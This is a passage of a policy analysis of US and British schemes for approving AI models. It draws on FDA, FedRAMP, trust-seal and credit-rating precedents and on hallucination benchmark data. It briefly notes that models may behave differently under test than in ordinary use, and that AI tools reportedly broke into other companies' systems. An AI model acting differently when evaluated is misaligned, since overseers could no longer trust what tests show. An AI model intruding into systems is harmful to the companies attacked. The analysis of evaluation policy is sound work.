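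Hundreds of these products have been approved, but insurance claims suggest that approval has not been enough to bring most of them into heavy use. Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2023) searched 11 billion American claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only two uses with more than 10,000 claims: assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing eye disease in people with diabetes. Use was concentrated in richer, urban areas and those with a teaching hospital.

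Both of the popular uses had separate payment, which most approved AI devices lack. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying hospitals for the heart analysis in 2018 and for the eye test in 2021, each about three years after the FDA authorised the first product. An insurer usually pays a fixed amount for reading a scan, whether or not software helped. A hospital that buys the software therefore bears the cost, while any benefit from earlier treatment may go to the patient or the insurer.

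Claims data somewhat understate how much these tools are used, because they count only tools with their own billing code. They miss stroke software that a hospital buys out of its general budget, for example. Payment may be a result of wide use as well as a cause, since a company is more likely to win a billing code for a product that doctors already use.

Hospitals have also adopted many predictive AI models without FDA review, including a widely used sepsis warning system from the electronic records company Epic. In a 2023 national survey, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, for example to identify patients whose condition might get worse. Of those hospitals, 79% got models from the company that supplied their electronic records. The ease of switching on a tool inside software the hospital already had seems to have mattered more than a regulator's approval. Only 61% of the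 hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on their own patients.

A bank that answers customers' questions more cheaply keeps the savings, so unlike a hospital, it doesn't need an insurer to pay for the model. Lack of payment is therefore a smaller obstacle in banking.

### FedRAMP and one security check for many agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, is the closest precedent for an approval meant to simplify purchasing. Before it began in 2011, each federal agency did its own security review of a cloud service, even if another agency had already reviewed it.

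Under FedRAMP's traditional route, a company finds an agency willing to sponsor its service. An accredited private assessor tests the service against a standard list of security controls, which has more than 300 entries at the middle of three levels. The agency decides from the results whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP then reviews the file and lists the service in a public marketplace. A second agency can use the same file, check its own settings and sign its own authorisation. Since December 2022, federal law has required agencies to presume that the existing assessment is adequate. Bank supervisors have not promised to treat certificates for AI models in a comparable way.

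The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted 926 authorisations at 24 large agencies in July 2019. It reported in January 2024 that the number had grown by about 60% by April 2023. Roughly 300 services were on the list by then, so on average about five agencies used each one. That is fewer than the seven users that a shared test needed to pay for itself in the invented banking example. Use varies widely between services, though, and the most popular ones save far more duplicated work than the rest.

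Whether FedRAMP saves money overall is unknown. Companies and agencies gave GAO cost estimates that ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, and GAO recommended that agencies start tracking their costs consistently. Authorisation often took a year or more. In 2019, 15 of the 24 agencies told GAO that they did not always use the programme, and one of them was using 90 cloud services that lacked FedRAMP authorisation. The growth in authorisations does not prove that approval speeds adoption, because federal policy requires agencies to use the programme and cloud computing was spreading everywhere in those years.

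Requiring a sponsor created a problem much like the one facing the maker of the first device in a category. The first agency to sponsor a product does most of the work, and later agencies benefit with little effort, so each would prefer that another agency go first. A company with a good product but no sponsor couldn't start the approval process.

In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced a reform called 20x. Under 20x, companies no longer need a sponsor, and they demonstrate their main protections through automated checks where possible, which replace much of the written description. That summer, GSA said the wait for FedRAMP's own review had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks. This doesn't include the months a company spends preparing. Most of the improvement came from processing files faster under the old rules, which suggests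 that much of the earlier delay was time spent in a queue.

In August 2025, FedRAMP began giving priority to AI chatbots and similar tools for federal staff's everyday work. It aimed to finish each authorisation in about two months, at first at the lowest security level. To qualify, a provider had to offer the account controls that large organisations expect, keep the government's data separate and show that agencies wanted the service. Agencies could already use some models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, through authorised cloud platforms run by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In each case, the authorisation covers the security of the service, not the accuracy of the model's answers.

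### What carries over to AI models

A delay has to be judged against the life of the product. The extra 7.2 months that Stern measured at the FDA equals 16–21% of the time that the first device in a category could expect to be alone on the market. For Fable 5, which was Anthropic's newest general model for 84 days, the same share would be 13 to 18 days. A 30-day review would be extremely fast for a stent, but it would take up 36% of those 84 days. The comparison is rough, because an AI model has rivals from the first day.

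Published criteria are probably the easiest lesson to apply, because their value doesn't depend on the human body or on a long product life, and publishing them costs little. The government could publish what it tests for, what evidence it wants and how long it expects a review to take, while keeping the test questions secret. That would address the usual objection that an attacker, or a developer who wants to cheat, could study the tests.

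Frequent updates make AI models harder to review than drugs. A drug keeps the same molecule for decades, while an AI developer may change its model or its safeguards within weeks of launch. Since 2022, the law has let medical device makers describe planned changes in their applications and, if the FDA approves the plan, make those changes without applying again. FedRAMP now lets cloud companies notify agencies of many significant changes that once required permission. Either method could work for a new safety filter or a small correction to a model, but not for a new model whose abilities its own developer can't predict, so a major release would still need new tests.

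AI models differ from drugs most in the variety of their uses. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and a trial can measure whether patients with those conditions get better. A general-purpose model may write code, answer questions about mortgages and summarise contracts. No trial can cover all of its uses, so a verdict that the model "works" would mean little. FedRAMP avoids this problem by checking the security that every agency needs from a cloud service and leaving the rest to each agency. AI approval could work the same way. A single assessment would cover security, data handling and resistance to known attacks, and each customer, such as a bank, would test the model for its own use.

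The drug and device studies are least useful for predicting how many AI models approval would prevent. Peltzman studied a law that added years of clinical trials, and Rogers studied the removal of requirements that cost tens of millions of dollars. A few weeks of government testing, done while the developer runs its own tests, would be a much smaller burden. The burden would be closer to those in the studies if officials could extend a review indefinitely, as the FDA could after 1962.

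## Whether an approval tells a buyer that a model is safe

European doctors used certain heart stents more as the results of American trials came in, because the trials measured something the doctors cared about. An approval of an AI model would deserve similar trust if the assessor had tested for the failures that worry the buyer, in the product the buyer will use. Certificates in other markets have often failed to meet this standard, and in one well-documented case, companies that held a certificate were less trustworthy than those that didn't.

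### What a hacking test misses

Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the American tests measure the hacking capabilities of the most advanced models. That focus is understandable, since the news came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. But a bank that uses a model to answer customers is more likely to be harmed by the model inventing a fee, showing one customer another's balance or treating some applicants unfairly than by its hacking.

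Invented facts are the easiest of these failures to measure. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, describe a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including business, law and health. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

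The next table gives rates from an updated version of the test. It combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
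| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

A hacking test would show none of these differences and could lead a bank to choose the wrong model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the older version of the hallucination test. A bank that wanted truthful answers for its customers would therefore prefer the newer model, even though an official worried about cyberattacks would see it as more dangerous.

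Even a test of truthfulness can't give one verdict that suits every buyer. The firm's scores imply that out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting gets 79 right and 12 wrong, while Gemini 4 Argon gets 48 right and only 2 wrong. Fable is better for a buyer who can easily catch mistakes, and Argon is better for one who thinks a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. An assessor who set a maximum hallucination rate of 20% would fail Fable, although it might be the better choice for many office uses.

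These figures are also a limited guide to banking. The test measures recall, whereas a bank's chatbot can look up the answer in the bank's help pages. Artificial Analysis also runs a customer-support test in which a model must search a large collection of documents and take several steps to resolve realistic banking requests. This test is closer to the chatbot's job, though it doesn't use the bank's own documents. Models can also behave differently under test than in ordinary use, so a good result in any test is only partial evidence.

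The simplest remedy is for the assessor to state on the certificate what it tested, at which settings, and what it left out. This takes almost no time. Testing for more kinds of failure takes longer, although an assessor with enough staff and computing power could run many of the tests at the same time. The bank would still have to run its own tests for data leaks and unfair decisions.

If a government published the results, each buyer could apply its own standard. Publishing some of the questions as well would not necessarily help developers cheat. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private, and across 86 models the average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on a 200-point scale. That is reassuring, but developers would have a stronger reason to prepare for a test that decided whether they could sell to banks. A government would need some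 time to remove dangerous details from a public report, but the model could launch before the report was published.

### When the product changes after the test

A certificate for "Gemini 4 Carbon" would be too vague because it wouldn't specify the effort setting. In the table, at medium effort the model guessed on 4% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and at high effort on 11%. A customer could switch settings without buying anything new.

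Buyers also can't assume that a newer version of a model is at least as good at everything. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but its hallucination rate was 59%, up from 50%. It may not have given more wrong answers, because it may have missed fewer questions in total. GPT-6.2 Sol also improved overall, but it lost 14 points on one coding-related test because it left out key facts more often than its predecessor.

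A new setting can make a model riskier even if the model stays the same. Suppose a bank first lets a chatbot read its help pages, then lets it issue refunds. The chatbot may misunderstand customers as often as before, but each misunderstanding can now cost money.

Reviewers could handle small updates to AI models the way the FDA handles some planned changes to medical devices, by approving them in advance. The manufacturer's plan must describe each planned change, how the manufacturer will test it, and what results the change must achieve.

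An AI developer could agree in advance that it may replace a safety filter if a repeat test shows that the model has not become less truthful. Suppose the model's hallucination rate was 10%, and the developer repeated the test with enough questions that the model failed to answer 500 of them correctly. If the true rate had risen to 15%, this check would detect the rise more than nine times out of ten. The same check would be useless for detecting a failure that had doubled in frequency to once in 5,000 answers.

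Such a plan takes time to write before the first approval but saves time later. For example, if a developer makes six changes a year and a full test takes 20 days, testing every change in full takes 120 days. If only two of the changes are major and the plan allows a two-day check for the other four, testing takes 48 days.

Certificates also need an expiry date, partly because tests become outdated. Artificial Analysis removed questions from its test that had become too easy to distinguish one model from another, and most scores then fell even though the models had not changed. Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest general model for 84 days, so a one-year certificate would still have been valid after a newer model came out. But a much shorter certificate could expire while the developer was waiting for a retest. Assessors could avoid such gaps by starting the retest before the old certificate expired.

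If certification is voluntary, the developer can release an update immediately, before it is retested. Cautious buyers can stay on the certified version until the assessor has finished, but only if the developer keeps that version running. Under a licensing law, all customers would have to wait for the retest.

### Web trust seals

Around 2000, shoppers unsure whether to trust a website could look for a seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine, which certified websites' privacy practices for a fee. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, had endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one.

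Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he served. SiteAdvisor's automated systems visited websites, entered a different email address in each sign-up form, and counted the messages that arrived. They also installed the sites' programs on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the certifiers' membership lists.

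Of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained after controlling for a site's popularity and type, and when comparing only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. One certified company made advertising software disguised as a printer driver to avoid removal. An email address given to another certified site received 485 messages a week.

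Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, the process Akerlof described in the market for used cars. A site that visitors have reason to distrust gains more from a seal than one they already trust. This does no harm if the certifier rejects untrustworthy sites, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had also concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required any member to change its practices.

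The untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of all 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman suggests that early members gave the seal a good reputation, which later members could exploit because users were slow to notice that the membership had become less trustworthy. The evidence for this rise is weaker than the main comparison because he had to judge past members by how their sites behaved later.

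TRUSTe rejected the study. According to TRUSTe (2006), 12% of applicants failed, and every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both sides could be right, because certification may have improved sites that started out worse than average without bringing them up to average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict, such as how many emails a site sent. Edelman replies that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. Banks could likewise read too much into a federal hacking test.

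BBBOnLine evaluated applicants more thoroughly. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites, about 1%, were untrustworthy. At the rate for other sites, about 7 would have been, so the difference could be due to chance. Its thoroughness also led to a backlog and slow decisions, and the privacy programme had issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants.

For AI, this danger is greatest in a voluntary scheme that is easy to pass and open to many little-known suppliers. The British adoption plan could create such a scheme if its standards are weak. The few frontier developers are more likely to all pass, which would make the certificate useless for choosing between them but not misleading.

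Assessors can make a seal more informative by publishing refusals and withdrawals as well as passes. Edelman also suggested that regulators publish complaints about certified sites. A developer would probably contest a public refusal, so the process would need time for an appeal. Someone must also check that assessors do the work they promise. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual rechecks.

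### How the law made credit ratings valuable

Buyers may also want a certificate because the law rewards them for having one. Credit ratings, the grades that agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's give to bonds, became valuable partly for this reason. From the 1930s, American regulators used ratings to decide which bonds banks could own. In 1975 the SEC let brokers hold less capital against bonds that recognised agencies had rated highly, and many other financial rules came to depend on the same agencies.

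Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their top rating to huge numbers of securities backed by home loans. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the official commission that investigated the crisis. White's *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* recounts that the American government sued S&P in February 2013, accusing it of fraud in rating such securities between 2004 and 2007. S&P settled in 2015 for about $1.4 billion without admitting it had broken the law.

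The agencies had made several mistakes, including being too optimistic about house prices, and they earned their fees from the companies whose securities they rated. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) isolates the effect of the legal benefit. It models an agency that can spend money to find out which bonds are good. If investors want ratings only for information, an agency that never investigates has nothing to sell them. But if regulators give highly rated bonds a privilege, such as a lower capital requirement, investors will pay something for a high rating even if it contains no information, because they still get the privilege.

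Opp and colleagues find that a modest privilege can make ratings either more or less informative, but always increases the number of highly rated bonds. If the privilege is large enough, the agency stops investigating and gives out high ratings freely, even if nobody in the model is fooled.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the turning point. An agency rates 100 bonds, half of which are good. A good bond is worth 10 more to investors than its price, and a bad one is worth 10 less. The agency can spend 2 per bond to identify the good ones, and investors know whether it does. Its fees capture the whole value of the bonds it rates highly.

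| Legal benefit per highly rated bond | Agency's profit if it investigates | Agency's profit if it passes everything | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | Investigate |
| 4 | 500 | 400 | Investigate |
| 6 | 600 | 600 | Either |
| 8 | 700 | 800 | Pass everything |

If the bonds are harder to assess, so that investigating each one costs 4, the turning point falls from a benefit of 6 to 2. Frontier models are very hard to assess, so even a small legal benefit might corrupt a private certifier of AI.

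A bank that buys an approved AI model might be able to do fewer checks of its own, face easier questions from its supervisor and have a defence in court. A government tester such as CAISI would be less likely to approve models too easily because it doesn't earn a fee for each one it passes, though ministers might still press it to approve a favoured company's model. The risk of lax approval is higher under the British plan, where a private assessor would issue certificates and regulators might count them towards a bank's duties.

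Congress responded to the failure of the ratings in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which ordered federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other measures of creditworthiness. The agencies took several years to do this, and financial firms had to do more analysis of their own. Limiting the legal benefit of an AI certificate from the start is easier. Supervisors could say that a certificate does not excuse a bank from any duty, though banks would then probably repeat some of the checks and save less time.

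### When buyers check less

Approval is meant to spare the bank from repeating work that the assessor has done well, but the bank risks also skipping checks that the assessor never did.

Suppose a bank's own checks catch 60% of the serious flaws that matter to it. The table shows how many of these flaws remain after both checks if the assessor's test catches 80% or 10% of them, assuming the bank still catches 60% of those the assessor misses. These figures are also invented.

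| Assessor's test | Flaws left if the bank keeps checking | Flaws left if the bank stops |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, catches 80% | 8% | 20% |
| Narrow, catches 10% | 36% | 90% |

A bank that stops checking models itself and relies on a government test is safer than before if the test is broad, but much worse off if it is narrow. A federal hacking test is narrow for a bank's purposes, so it could leave customers less safe if the bank's managers mistook it for a general approval.

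Fewer checks also make it less likely that anyone will find a flaw. If 50 banks examine a model independently and each has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is more than 99%. If 45 of them don't look because the model has been approved, the chance falls to 41%. The banks lose this protection only if a bank that found the flaw would have told the supplier or the other banks, which banks don't always do.

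A bank could still run its own short test for every important use, even when the model has a certificate. In the earlier example, grading 3,000 customer-service answers took 150 hours. Staff could do that while the lawyers negotiate the contract, so it need not delay the launch. A small bank with no staff to spare would have to pay someone else or wait.

### Who is liable for an approved model

If an approved chatbot gives a bank's customer false information about a loan and the customer loses money, the customer will normally complain to the bank. The approval doesn't remove the bank's legal duties. The bank may then try to recover the money from the developer, but their contract may cap the amount.

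Whether approval protects a developer from lawsuits would depend on how Congress wrote the law. Approval has different legal effects for different medical products. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's full approval of a high-risk device blocks most claims under state law that the device was unsafe. A year later it ruled that a patient could sue a drug company over an inadequate warning even though the FDA had approved the label. Rogers' finding that some devices became safer when their makers lost a legal defence is a reason to allow lawsuits over approved AI models. Developers would then keep looking for faults after approval, but they might take longer to release a model if they remained fully liable for it.

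Private assessors usually try to avoid liability. Edelman notes that TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certificates and that BBBOnLine disclaimed responsibility for its listings. He suggested making certifiers liable when they fail to take reasonable care. The Dodd-Frank Act tried something similar with rating agencies, exposing them to more liability when a company quoted their ratings in the official documents for a sale of securities. The agencies then refused to let companies quote their ratings. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for some asset-backed securities, so those sales could not go ahead until the SEC waived the requirement within days.

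A government tester is harder to sue. American law generally protects officials' judgements from claims for damages, but not their failure to follow a mandatory rule. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that had infected their child, because they alleged that officials had licensed it without test data that the rules required. The voluntary AI framework has no published mandatory rules, so a bank or customer would have little basis for a claim. If Congress wrote detailed testing duties into a licensing law, victims would have a stronger basis for a claim, and officials would have another reason to review models slowly.

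## Effects on small developers, open-weight models and foreign competition

Preparing a model for government testers takes much the same work whether it will have ten thousand customers or a hundred million. A large company can spread the cost over far more sales, so even a quick and accurate review can discourage small developers from competing.

### Why review costs small developers more

Suppose, using invented figures, that review costs $2 million per model, approval raises sales by 8%, and half of any extra revenue is profit.

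| Revenue from the model | Review cost as a share of revenue | Profit from extra sales | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | $0.8 million | −$1.2 million |
| $50 million | 4% | $2 million | 0 |
| $500 million | 0.4% | $20 million | +$18 million |
| $5 billion | 0.04% | $200 million | +$198 million |

The same review hurts the smallest developer and is very profitable for the largest. But approval may help an unknown developer more than a famous one that customers already trust. If approval raised the smallest firm's sales by 30%, the firm would gain $3 million, which is $1 million more than the review costs.

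Delay also hurts small firms more than large ones. A start-up that spends $3 million a month and has nothing else to sell loses $3 million of its savings for each month it waits. Google can pay its staff from advertising revenue while it waits.

Governments can reduce this burden by charging small firms less, as the FDA does when it waives the fee for a small company's first drug application. They can also exempt small firms altogether. A revenue threshold is easy to check, but it exempts a small laboratory even if its model is dangerous. A threshold based on capability would cover that laboratory and exempt a large company whose models are ordinary. Under either threshold, exempt firms could lose customers because they lack approval, unless they can volunteer for review.

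### What happened under privacy and labour rules

The best evidence on regulation and small firms comes from laws that don't involve product review. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

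Janssen and colleagues argue that the loss of apps was harmful, even though many apps have hardly any users. Their reason is that nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so a market with half as many attempts also gets fewer hits. Their model of the app market implies that in the long run the GDPR reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

The fall in new apps is large and its timing fits the privacy rules, but the Play Store is a worldwide market, so there was no unaffected group of apps to use as a comparison. Google also tightened its technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, which may account for part of the drop. The long-run figure depends on the study's economic model as well as the data, and it leaves out the value of better privacy.

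*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021) compares French companies just below 50 employees with other firms. At 50 employees, a company takes on extra duties, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff. The share of firms that innovate, measured by patents, dropped sharply just below that threshold. When demand grew in their export markets, most firms patented more, but firms just under 50 employees responded much less. A successful invention would have made them grow and take on the extra duties.

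A dip at exactly that size is hard to explain any other way. The estimate for the whole economy is less certain because it again depends on a model. The estimated loss is about 5% of innovation, the same as a tax of about 2.5% on profits would cause. The loss was in minor improvements, with little measured effect on radical inventions.

A leading AI developer is unlikely to do what the French firms did, because it would be giving up billions of dollars in revenue to avoid a review that costs a few million. It might respond to a capability threshold by making its model worse at hacking, which would be a good result for a security policy. But a developer can't aim just below a classified threshold.

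Both laws differ from product review in ways that limit the comparison. The GDPR imposes permanent duties on almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including hobbyists, and it applied at once to apps already on sale. The French duties depend on a firm's size, whatever it makes. Neither law requires an official to examine a product before release, and neither gives an unknown firm an approval it can show customers. The studies are good evidence that compliance costs discourage small firms, but they can't show whether approval would win those firms enough customers to offset the costs. A review that covers only a handful of advanced developers also could not cause a loss as broad as that of a third of all apps.

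### Which developers the American framework reaches

Axios reported, citing people briefed on the August 2026 framework, that it covers only closed models (those whose developers do not release the trained parameters) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework was most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that SpaceX and Meta might not be covered. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds would also exempt nearly every start-up.

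For now, the burden of review falls mainly on companies with the resources to handle it. But a growing laboratory can't easily tell when its models will need review, because the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The terms are also demanding for a company that has never worked with classified material. Axios' sources said that during the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Limiting access could also delay large developers' next models, because their researchers may be unable to use their best model for a month.

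Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible. This makes the results more relevant to buyers but gives developers less opportunity to complete the review while they are still finishing the model.

Reviews affect start-ups that build products on other companies' models, even though the start-ups don't face review themselves. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June, any feature that depended on it stopped working. In September, two people in this part of the industry filed statements supporting a lawsuit to make the framework public: an investor whose firm founds and funds AI companies (Chavez 2026, *Declaration of Tom Chavez*) and the head of a company that makes AI software for litigators (Rothrock 2026, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*).

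### The dispute over the unpublished framework

Accounts differ on who saw the framework and when. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reportedly reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing on 4 August. The three may have seen only an early version. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those at the briefing. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally left smaller and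 open-source companies out of its discussions.

Officials justified the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still evolving, according to Mitchell in the Daily Signal. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology policy group, told her there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "there is no good reason to hide how the program works."

Twenty-eight organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential. But they argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator.

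An insider's most direct advantage is time. A company that knows what the testers want can prepare while it trains the model, whereas an outsider has to guess or ask. Insiders can also suggest changes to the rules before anyone else can object. If customers come to see review as a mark of quality, a company that doesn't know how to get reviewed will lack that mark. These advantages are expected rather than measured. A start-up whose models are years from the threshold loses little by not knowing the terms.

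The Protect Democracy Project sued on 1 September for the text of the pre-release review framework, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It had to list them, however, and the list, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), shows that the framework is seven pages long.

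Another 28 records are messages to AI developers, dated 25 June to 17 September, that name the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. The government says it drew these names from customer lists that it must keep confidential. If so, early access goes mainly to companies that were already customers of the leading developers. A competitor that isn't on a list gets the model later and can't find out how to get on one. As of early December, no court appears to have ordered the White House to publish the framework.

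### Why open-weight models are hard to review

Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 in June because customers reached it over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it after release, since thousands of people may already have copies on their own computers. A reviewer's mistake is therefore much more serious when the model is open-weight.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a flaw that causes 10 units of harm a month. If the model is closed and its developer withdraws it after one month, the total harm is 10. If the model is open and people keep using their copies for two years, the total is 240. A review with a 5% chance of catching the flaw before release would prevent, on average, 0.5 units of harm in the first case and 12 in the second. On this reasoning, the framework exempts the models for which such a review is most valuable. The argument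 is weaker if an equally capable model is already free to download, because holding back a second one prevents little additional harm.

Anyone with a copy can also remove the model's safeguards or train it further, for example on material about hacking, so a reviewer who tests the safeguards learns little about what the model will do in other hands. CAISI tests models with their safeguards removed, which therefore suits open models well. A reviewer can go further and try to make the model dangerous, as OpenAI did with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. But no reviewer can try everything that thousands of users might do over several years, with better methods than exist today.

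One clear advantage of an open model for a bank is that the downloaded file stays the same until somebody alters it, whereas a closed model may change after its test. The bank can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that its copy is the one the government examined. But customising the model changes the fingerprint, and many buyers choose open models to customise them. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* adds that a bank running such a model itself takes on more of the responsibility for containing it.

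Being exempt from review could help or hurt developers of open models. They avoid the delay and expense, which helps those trying to catch up with the leaders. But Nolan reports a fear that customers will turn to "government-approved" closed models. An untested open model may be safe, but customers can't tell, because its developer had no clear way to submit it for testing.

The administration soon appeared to reconsider. At the briefing on 4 August, officials said they might extend the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell. About a week later PYMNTS, citing a report in WIRED, wrote that the White House was preparing to include such models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. On 2 September, Allen still described the framework as covering models whose developers don't release their code, and by early December the White House did not appear to have announced a change.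 Because the framework's text is secret, officials could have added open models without telling the public.

Some of the industry would resist government review. Microsoft (2026) argued in an August letter that American leadership in AI depends less on any one frontier model than on a strong, open ecosystem that reaches every sector. Even a voluntary review could hold back such an ecosystem if developers came to see releasing a model without review as reckless.

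### Does review hand the market to China?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, soon after the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the restriction of GPT-5.6. Claims Journal reported that it rivalled more expensive American systems, and investors began to question whether American companies could sustain their spending on chips and data centres. Sacks blamed the push for government approval, among other things.

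The dates don't support the idea that review caused Kimi K3's success. Fable 5 had returned on 1 July and GPT-5.6 had been on general sale since 9 July, so customers who tried Kimi K3 on its first day could compare it with both. Moonshot must have started work on the model well before the American government first intervened in June. Chinese developers also need approval before they can offer a model to the public in China.

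Future reviews could still narrow the American lead. If China is eight months behind and every American release waits one month, customers would see a lead of only seven months. The lead would keep shrinking only if each review also slowed work on the next model, which is why the reported limits on employees' access matter.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs found that start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The reasons they give do not include delays to American models. As Republicans, the chairs would have had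 little motive to hide harm from regulation, though they may not have asked the companies about it.

Government review can't explain why Airbnb chose Alibaba's Qwen, because the choice came first. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. The government held back an American model eight months later.

A delay can still change a close decision. Suppose an American model costs a company $100 a month, a Chinese one costs $30, and the company values the American model's better quality at $60 a month. It chooses the Chinese model because the $70 saving exceeds the value of the better quality. If a new American model raised that value to $80, the company would switch, and a one-month review would make it wait a month to do so. Most buyers' decisions are not this close. But the House chairs warned that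 removing Chinese models later would take years, so a customer who picks one during a delay may be slow to switch back.

On this evidence, releasing a cheap American open-weight model would compete with Kimi K3 more directly than launching an expensive closed model earlier. The House chairs recommended building up such open-weight models. So far the August framework leaves American developers free to release them, which weakens the claim that it favours China. However, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese developers. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and the review does not cover them either.

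The framework could hardly have covered Chinese models, because it depends on developers wanting the American government's goodwill, and a Chinese developer such as Moonshot has little reason to give the NSA an unreleased model. The administration has considered other measures for Chinese models, including trade restrictions, an official warning against using them, and a rule that American companies could host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

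### Would approval favour domestic models?

If regulated buyers came to expect approval, models without it would be at a disadvantage, and Chinese models would almost certainly lack it. The size of the disadvantage depends on how supervisors treat unapproved models. In the earlier banking example, a certificate saved a bank 160 hours of checks per model, or $24,000 at $150 an hour. A large bank could recover that quickly by using a much cheaper model, so a certificate that only saved work would steer few heavy users away from Chinese models. Many more would avoid them if examiners started to question every bank that used an unapproved model.

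A review scheme informs buyers if any developer can apply, the tests measure something that matters to buyers, and a foreign model that passes gets the same certificate as a domestic one. It protects domestic companies instead if it excludes foreign models regardless of their quality. The August framework looks closer to protection, since Ramkumar describes it as covering only closed American models. A Canadian or French developer could not earn the same signal to buyers, even with an excellent closed model. But the White House designed the framework as a security measure and gives buyers no verdict, so any advantage for American companies is so far mostly potential.

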